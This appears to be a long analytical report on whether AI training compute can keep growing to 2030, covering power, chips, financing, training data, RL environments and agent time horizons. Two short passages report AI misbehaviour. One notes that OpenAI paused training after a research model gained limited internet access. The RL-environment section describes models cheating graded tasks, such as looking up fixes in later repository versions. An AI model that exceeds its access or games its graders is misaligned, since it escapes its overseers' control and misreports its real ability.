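Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) forecast that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute kept growing fourfold each year, it would increase about 4,000 times in six years and reach the forecast level.

Epoch AI then looked for anything that would physically prevent such a run. For each possible limit, it estimated the 2030 supply, the share one developer could obtain, and the largest run that share would allow. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one developer could get 10–40% of the available chips or power.

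| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

To estimate the power needed, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. The chips, cooling and other equipment needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power required by a factor of 24, so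 the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's training run, or 6 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is enough for around a million US homes.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. It did not try to predict whether developers would pay for the necessary computers, which it thought would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

So far, the largest training runs have kept up with the forecast. Its trend implies about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27 FLOP if the New York Times estimate is right. If training compute grew about 3.8-fold a year from there, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2030.

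In later work, Epoch AI kept its view of what is feasible but became more doubtful about the pace. Its *AI in 2030* (2025) concluded that compute, investment and energy use could all keep growing exponentially to 2030. The report listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that investors would commit money in steps and that each step would take longer than the last.

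### Electric power

Developers have obtained electricity faster than the 2024 forecast assumed. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 GW two years earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimated that each company would have 3–4 GW at the end of 2026 and about 10 GW a year later. The 2024 forecast's best guess was that the largest US developer could gather about 8 GW for a single training run by 2030.

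A developer can't use all of its power for one run. Epoch AI estimated that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If OpenAI had 12 GW and used a third of it (4 GW) for one run, the run could reach about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP at the efficiency that the 2024 forecast assumed for 2030. OpenAI would have two or three more years to expand.

The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, held the record earlier in 2026 with about 1.1 GW. At the same growth rate, the largest site would pass 5 GW in 2028, two years before 2030, the date for which Epoch AI considered that size feasible.

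The electricity grid could still slow this growth. In the US, a new transmission line typically takes about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited five years on average for a grid connection. Developers can avoid some of these delays by building gas or solar plants next to their data centres, which takes less than two years. The cost is manageable. Epoch AI estimated that even if developers had to pay for all the new power plants, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030.

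### What one data centre could train

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, can be used to convert gigawatts into training compute. The calculation requires five assumptions:

1. The site has 1.2 GW of power, the capacity that its developer, Crusoe, planned for 2026.
2. Its chips match one million H100s, Epoch AI's estimate for November 2026. This works out at 1,200 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1,700 for an actual H100, because newer chips are more efficient.
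3. Each H100-equivalent can perform 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format.
4. The chips reach 40% of that speed on average.
5. The whole site works on one run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

The run would then use

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the total, and training for nine months would triple it. With both changes, the site could perform about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 11 such sites.

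A larger site, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is enough for 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months under the same assumptions, or 7 × 10^28 in nine months with 8-bit arithmetic. One site could therefore supply about a third of the compute for the run in Epoch AI's forecast, two years early.

Hyperion would nevertheless fall slightly below the recent trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would reach about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Companies may still announce larger sites for that date, but they have little time left to build them.

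### Chips and memory

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Shipments of Google's chips are growing faster for now. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

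The 2024 forecast estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. The table shows what two growth rates for new sales would provide by the end of 2029, ignoring chips that wear out:

| Yearly growth in new sales | World total (H100-equivalents) | One developer's fifth | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
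|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 180 million | 36 million | 3.6 × 10^29 |
| 2.5-fold | 870 million | 174 million | 1.7 × 10^30 |

Chip supply would therefore allow the forecast training run even if growth slowed sharply. The run would take about 11% of the developer's chips at the faster growth rate but about 55% at the slower one, and developers now use most of their compute for experiments and serving customers.

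The faster rate requires manufacturers to keep expanding production of high-bandwidth memory and capacity for advanced packaging. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. In 2024, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, planned to increase its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. If the number of chips grows at that rate and each year's chips are 1.4 times as fast as the previous year's, computing power grows about 2.2-fold a year, close to the recent trend. Forecasts for growth in memory production ranged from 45% to 60% a year.

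Memory also affects how large a model is worth training. To generate each token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and a model spread over too many racks responds slowly. Nesov estimates that this limits models to about 10 trillion parameters in 2026. He expects new racks to remove the limit by 2028. Developers could then run a model with 240 trillion parameters, and training compute would become the main constraint on size.

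The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects memory and processors to be the main bottlenecks by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of his views. He thinks the US could add 20 GW of power a year without much trouble. The 2024 forecast ranked power as a tighter limit than chips, but developers' success in finding power since then gives Patel's view some support.

### Communication delays

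A very large run could also take too long because training updates the parameters after each batch of data, so one batch must finish before the next begins. A developer with more chips can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size, increasing them further adds little to what the model learns.

Epoch AI calculated that delays in processing each batch would prevent training runs larger than 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP, a limit at least 15 times the size of its forecast run. Each layer of a transformer requires at least eight rounds of calculation and communication per batch. When the chips share a server, a round takes about 14 microseconds, so each layer takes about 110 microseconds. A model with 100 layers therefore needs at least 11 milliseconds per batch, however many chips the developer uses. Communication between servers raises the delay to roughly 400 microseconds per layer.

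Using several distant sites adds further delay. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking US data centres, and each update requires two trips, so a 300-day run could include at most 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that many updates would still allow a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

Bandwidth between sites is a tighter limit. With one of today's network switches at each site, sharing one update to a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds, which would limit the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected that more and faster switches could raise this limit to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP by 2030. Extra fibre and switches are cheap compared with the chips they connect, so bandwidth is unlikely to stop a developer that can afford the rest of the run.

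### Can revenue pay for it?

Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, it projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, these companies would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep expanding.

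New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for 1.1 GW. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt as high as $50 billion, according to The Information. At these prices, a developer would need roughly $320–500 billion of investment to add another 10 GW.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied how Anthropic pays for its expansion and concluded that capital is not the main bottleneck for AI in the near term, whereas The Information describes it as the main one. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that part but charged 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Other lenders provided about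 $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment, and Google covered part of the risk.

These deals show that a developer can get chips long before it has the money to buy them. But they also commit Anthropic to payments that it can make only if its revenue keeps growing, so they only postpone the financial limit.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over five years, they would cost $179 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, and at that pace it would reach $179 billion a year within eight months. At 10% a quarter, it would take two and a half years.

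Anthropic roughly broke even on its operations in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge.) The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, almost 60% of its revenue. OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about twice its annualized revenue as of February.

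The leading developers have also increased their compute faster than the world's chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year from a 20% share while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by mid-2029. Their growth would have to slow before then unless chip production sped up.

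Faster production would be very expensive. The big cloud companies' capital spending has grown about 70% a year. If worldwide AI investment grows at that rate from $1 trillion in 2026, it will reach about $5 trillion in 2029, more than 4% of today's world output. Epoch AI estimates that investment would have to more than double each year for the world's compute to grow fourfold annually, and it considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

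Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that past growth will continue. When ChatGPT appeared, factories were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch to AI chips. The first years of growth were unusually easy because the industry could use this spare capacity, which is no longer available.

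### Lead times and deliberate delays

Even a company with enough money has to wait for what it buys. Epoch AI estimated these lead times for different levels of investment in compute:

| Investment | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
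| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. These delays accumulate because investors want to see returns from one step before paying for the next. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, it would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

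This slowdown hasn't yet appeared at the leading developers. OpenAI plans to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025, and companies have built gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Investors, including Anthropic's lenders, have also committed money well before seeing returns. But chip factories are harder to speed up. A new factory that takes four to five years to build will contribute little by 2030 unless work has already begun, so most additional chip supply will have to come from existing factories and those now under construction.

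Developers can also choose to pause training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Even if both pauses had stopped all training, they would have delayed OpenAI by less than four weeks. If compute grows fourfold a year, a four-week delay leaves a developer with about 10% less compute on a given date, and a one-year delay leaves it with 75% less.

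An agreed limit could have a much larger effect. IT之家 reports that Pachocki has proposed using pretraining loss as a common speed limit for the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes that developers can agree on shared limits, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Better algorithms would let developers reach a loss limit with less compute each year, so the limit could stop pretraining runs from growing well before chips or power did. Kaplan objects that the limit might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which it would not restrict. In that case, total training compute could keep growing.

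Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports stronger regulation but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay quoted by Mowshowitz. He argues that authoritarian states might take the lead. Voluntary delays will probably remain short without an agreement between competitors.

### Three paths to 2030

The paths below all start with a largest training run of 10^27 FLOP in late 2026 and differ in how fast developers' spending on compute grows. They share two assumptions: a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year as it did the year before, and the largest run keeps the same share of its developer's compute spending. The last two columns apply the same growth to a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute, about Anthropic's current rate, and keeps its current ratio of revenue to compute spending.

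| Path | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Largest run in late 2030 (FLOP) | Company's compute spending in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5× | 2× | 1.6 × 10^28 | $200 billion a year | $340 billion a year |
| Middle | 2.2× | 3× | 8 × 10^28 | $940 billion a year | $1.6 trillion a year |
| High | 3× | 4× | 2.6 × 10^29 | $3.2 trillion a year | $5.5 trillion a year |

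On the high path, one company's revenue would equal about 9% of what the world's workers now earn, which Epoch AI puts at $60 trillion a year. That is hard to imagine unless AI is by then doing a large part of the world's work. The middle path also requires more revenue than any company has ever earned. On the low path, a developer would need about five times Anthropic's current revenue, which is well within reach if demand keeps growing.

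A developer with the middle path's spending could reach the high path's training run by giving that run about 3.5 times as large a share of its compute. OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending on final runs in 2024, so it has room to do this. The shift would leave less compute for experiments and for serving customers, and Anthropic's recent progress suggests that experiments may be the better use.

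Nesov's independent estimate is close to the middle path. He expects runs of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, which implies about 10^29 in 2030. His 2026 starting point of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP may be too high, since he attributes it to Claude Mythos 5, and Kaplan says outsiders usually overestimate the compute used for Claude models. If the largest run of 2026 was half the size assumed in the table, every path would end at half the compute, a much smaller difference than the sixteenfold gap between the low and high paths.

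## Will training data run short?

Public text is unlikely to limit a training run of 10^28 FLOP, but a run of 10^29 would probably need more good text than the open web can supply, even if developers train on the same text more than once. Developers can fill part of the gap with private data and text written by models. The shortage of tasks for reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to fix, because few tasks outside mathematics and code have answers that a program can check.

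### How much text does a large run need?

Making a model larger without adding data soon stops helping, because the data penalty in the Chinchilla formula stays the same. At the balanced ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute rule C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6)

A run of 10^28 FLOP needs about 180 trillion tokens and a model with 9 trillion parameters. The data needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run 100 times as large needs only ten times as much text.

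The run would need about 30% less text if half the compute went to RL, which uses tasks instead of text. It would need more if the developer wanted a smaller model that is cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same run would need about 410 trillion tokens.

### How much public text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and a quarter of a token per byte. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2.1 quadrillion.

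Epoch AI then adjusted its estimate for data quality and repetition. Filtering experiments suggested that developers could use only 10–40% of web text without hurting performance, but training on that portion several times could be worth having three to five times as much data. With both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion. Because that figure includes repetition, it corresponds to only about 60–100 trillion distinct tokens.

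Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single training run would use the whole effective stock of data between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028 with a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers trained on five times the balanced number of tokens per parameter, this would happen a year earlier.

So far there is no sign that a single run has used the whole stock. The forecast assumed that datasets would grow from around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 at the historical rate of 2.4-fold a year, reaching 58 trillion in 2026. GPT-6 Astra would also have needed about 58 trillion if it was a balanced pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP. The disclosed datasets are smaller: more than 32 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), about 12.5 trillion in *Motif 3* (2026) and a target of about 20 trillion in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). The leading US companies don't disclose theirs, so the largest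 dataset could be much bigger.

Training data will run short sooner in some languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

### How far can repetition stretch the text?

A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model could train on the same text about four times with almost no loss of quality. Useful gains continued to about 16 passes and ended at 40, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

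Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They compared each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text:

value of a repeated token = (fresh tokens needed for the same loss − distinct tokens) / repeated tokens

Suppose a model trains four times on the same 1 trillion tokens and ends with the loss it would have reached on 3.1 trillion fresh ones. The 3 trillion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 2.1 trillion fresh tokens would have, so each was worth 0.7 of a fresh token.

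In the experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. If the first of five passes counts in full and the other four count half, the total is equivalent to three times the distinct text, which is the low end of the allowance Villalobos and colleagues made for repetition.

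The table applies this to the three spending paths to 2030, assuming 80 trillion distinct tokens and a run devoted entirely to pretraining:

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 10^27 | 58 trillion | 0.7 |
| Low path | 1.6 × 10^28 | 230 trillion | 2.9 |
| Middle path | 8 × 10^28 | 520 trillion | 6.5 |
| High path | 2.6 × 10^29 | 930 trillion | 12 |

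On the low path, making three passes over the data would do little harm. The middle path repeats data past the point where repeated tokens lose half their value, and the high path goes far past it.

Heavy repetition can even make a model worse, because it starts to memorise the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes and to the number of parameters per distinct token. For a small test run with 500 million distinct tokens, the optimum under the earlier law was a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. Under the new law it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model predicted text better.

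Lovelace and colleagues also cut the penalty by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. Better training methods can therefore get more out of limited text. But the models in both studies had at most about 2 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than a model trained in a balanced run of 10^28 FLOP would have, so it is uncertain how many passes over the same text would be useful for a frontier model.

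### Images, video and private data

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the effective stock of text would multiply it 6.5-fold, but demand growing 2.4-fold a year would use up the increase in about two years. It is also unclear how much training on video would help a model with subjects such as contract law.

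Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens of text. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, by the same study's estimate. It would also seriously violate users' privacy. Much of the text is low quality, and rival companies control different parts of it.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data, though that figure doesn't show how much of the rest would improve a model. Specialised records, such as hospital data or a company's internal documents, may be more useful than sheer volume, but they cost money. Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, estimates that AI developers spend about $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers and expects total spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030.

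### Can models write their own training text?

Models can easily produce enough text, but producing text that teaches a model something new is difficult. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which each model was trained on the previous model's output. The text became more uniform and less realistic with each generation. A model tends to produce unusual cases less often than people do, so the next model is trained on fewer of them and produces even fewer. Other experiments reduced the problem by keeping human text in the training data or making the synthetic text more varied.

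Developers now routinely combine the two. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, including synthetic reasoning and agent data, some of which came from stronger open models. These results are consistent with the collapse experiments, in which models learned from unfiltered model output over several generations.

Synthetic data works best in mathematics and code because checking an answer is easier than finding it. If a model solves a hard problem in only 5% of attempts, 64 independent attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one correct solution. A checker can pick it out, and the developer can then train the model on work much better than its usual output. AlphaGeometry, a system for geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. Business plans have no comparable checker. Another model can grade them, but it may miss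 the same mistakes as the model that wrote them.

### Better data as a source of efficiency

Better data may also account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. In an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, which is his best guess, DeepSeek-V3's training recipe should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. He doubts that design differences can explain such a large gap.

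Ho thinks the researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case for data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Simple filtering also helps. According to the LLM-jp-4 report, FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of web pages selected for educational value, substantially improves results in science and mathematics.

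But selection alone probably can't explain several-fold yearly gains. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which discarding weaker text helped less than tripling the dataset, and another in which selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data. If data is the main explanation, most of the gain must come from text that experts or stronger models created.

Ho is not sure that the numbers support data as the explanation. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress. Methods that work better at scale are a competing explanation, and he thinks both matter. He considers data the better explanation for the year before he wrote, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. The hundredfold saving in training a GPT-2-level model also supports this explanation, since data was the largest single factor in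 one rough breakdown of the saving.

### Can developers build enough tasks for RL?

RL eases the shortage of text because the model generates its own experience, but someone has to supply the tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build RL environments. An environment is the software in which a model acts, such as a code repository or an imitation of Airbnb's website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which might run tests on the model's code or check that the model found the cheapest flat.

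Developers also have to keep replacing tasks that have become too easy. Interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping the task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for training on each task. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and training on them would cost another $1.2 billion. 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects AI developers' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026, with the best software tasks selling for more than $10,000 each. Those budgets are still small compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI alone expects to spend on compute.

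Money doesn't guarantee good tasks. Models find ways to cheat, such as by looking up the fix in a later version of the repository, and closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up "the number one bottleneck". Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for leading developers, told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that if developers rush, "you'll just produce slop". He said the supply of experts also limits production.

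Suppliers are extending RL to tasks that have no single right answer. To train a model to make slides, they build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants or designers to write a scoring guide, as ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes. The model then learns to satisfy the guide, which may not fully match what a client wants.

None of this appears to be an immediate obstacle. METR found no sign that a lack of data would stop Anthropic's progress within a year, though it was not confident. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that a sudden improvement in environments is also unlikely to push progress above its trend.

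### Will skills transfer to fields with little feedback?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most kinds of work. Code is unusual because the web contains the work itself, whereas for running a company or negotiating a treaty it mostly has descriptions and advice. Reed argues that learning more from each example can't solve this if there are no relevant examples.

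He doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap either. A simulated market can't show what real customers will want, because nobody knows until the customers choose. Even in coding, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass one popular benchmark's automated tests. He concludes that progress outside coding will require slow, expensive use of AI in the real economy.

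Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that a model could transfer its way of learning even when particular skills don't transfer. Law and medicine require different knowledge, but a person who moves between them doesn't start from nothing. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that learning can be much more efficient. If AI researchers found a comparable method, a small sample of real tasks might be enough to confirm that it works in a new field.

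The evidence on today's methods favours Reed. Chetan Rane of the data company Scale AI sees "some amount of generalization" from RL but also "fundamental limitations", as Kantrowitz reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026). One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Davidson's argument depends on a learning method that nobody has demonstrated, so these observations can't refute it. Until someone finds such a method, progress in fields with little feedback will depend partly on how many customers let AI companies learn from the work their models do.

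## How did capable AI agents emerge, and how fast are they improving?

Capable agents emerged over several years, as developers gave language models tools and trained them to carry out longer tasks. In March 2025, the best public models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, 2026) reports that by November 2026 this task length had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Those figures are for well-defined tasks that a program can grade. Agents are less reliable in ordinary work, and success rates above 50% require much shorter tasks.

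### What turns a model into an agent

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to a program called a scaffold, which runs a loop:

1. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser.
2. The model writes some reasoning, then a request to use one of the tools.
3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to a transcript.
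4. The model reads the transcript and writes its next request. The loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

An agent fixing a bug might run the program's tests, read the error message, open the file that caused it, change a line and run the tests again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding scaffolds that let a model work this way.

The transcript is the agent's memory of earlier steps. When it becomes too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold must shorten it, for example by having the model write a summary, and a detail lost in the process can spoil later work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore calls a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of earlier work or recovering from errors, however many steps it takes. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but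 only two changed anything outside its workspace. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Step counts can also mislead because repeated failures can stretch a 20-step task to 80 steps.

Early agents had tools and a transcript but often got stuck. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compares 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with 32 by the reasoning model o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only two. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, in 16 runs. The comparison is imperfect because o1 solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. But we would expect reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with many steps to reduce this kind of repetition, since it rewards attempts that eventually reach the goal.

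### Why small gains in reliability matter so much

Errors compound over an agent's steps as they do over the tokens of a long answer. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing all n steps, p^n, falls to 50% after

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the number of steps it can complete with 80% reliability.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 80% overall success |
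|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent complete tasks about ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete. Task length can therefore grow exponentially without a sudden breakthrough if the error rate falls by a steady percentage each year.

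Correcting mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it can complete about 693 steps instead of 69.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord proposed a version of this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

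METR's data only roughly fit a constant failure rate, which implies that tasks at 80% reliability should be about a third as long as tasks at 50% (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). Kwa and colleagues found that they were a quarter to a sixth as long. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an even wider gap for that model, with 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

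Success also falls more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At a constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, so agents would complete about 21% of tasks that take four to eight hours, but the estimate was 35%. Staff may give agents only the long tasks that suit agents, which could explain part of the difference.

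Repeated attempts at the same task provide stronger evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to the length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR typically runs an agent six times on each task. If failures occurred at random at a constant rate, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3–7% of tasks this long.

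*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Success therefore depends heavily on whether the task contains something the agent can't do, and less on bad luck at some step. A failed agent will often fail again if rerun on the same task.

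The error rate can also change during a task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a complete plan and all the information they needed, so they only had to carry out simple steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the transcript already contained some. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning models largely avoided it.

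The constant-failure model explains why small gains in reliability can let agents complete much longer tasks. But it is a poor way to use the task length agents can handle at one success rate to estimate the length they can handle at another.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures each task by how long it takes a person, not by how many steps it has. Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest took a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours.

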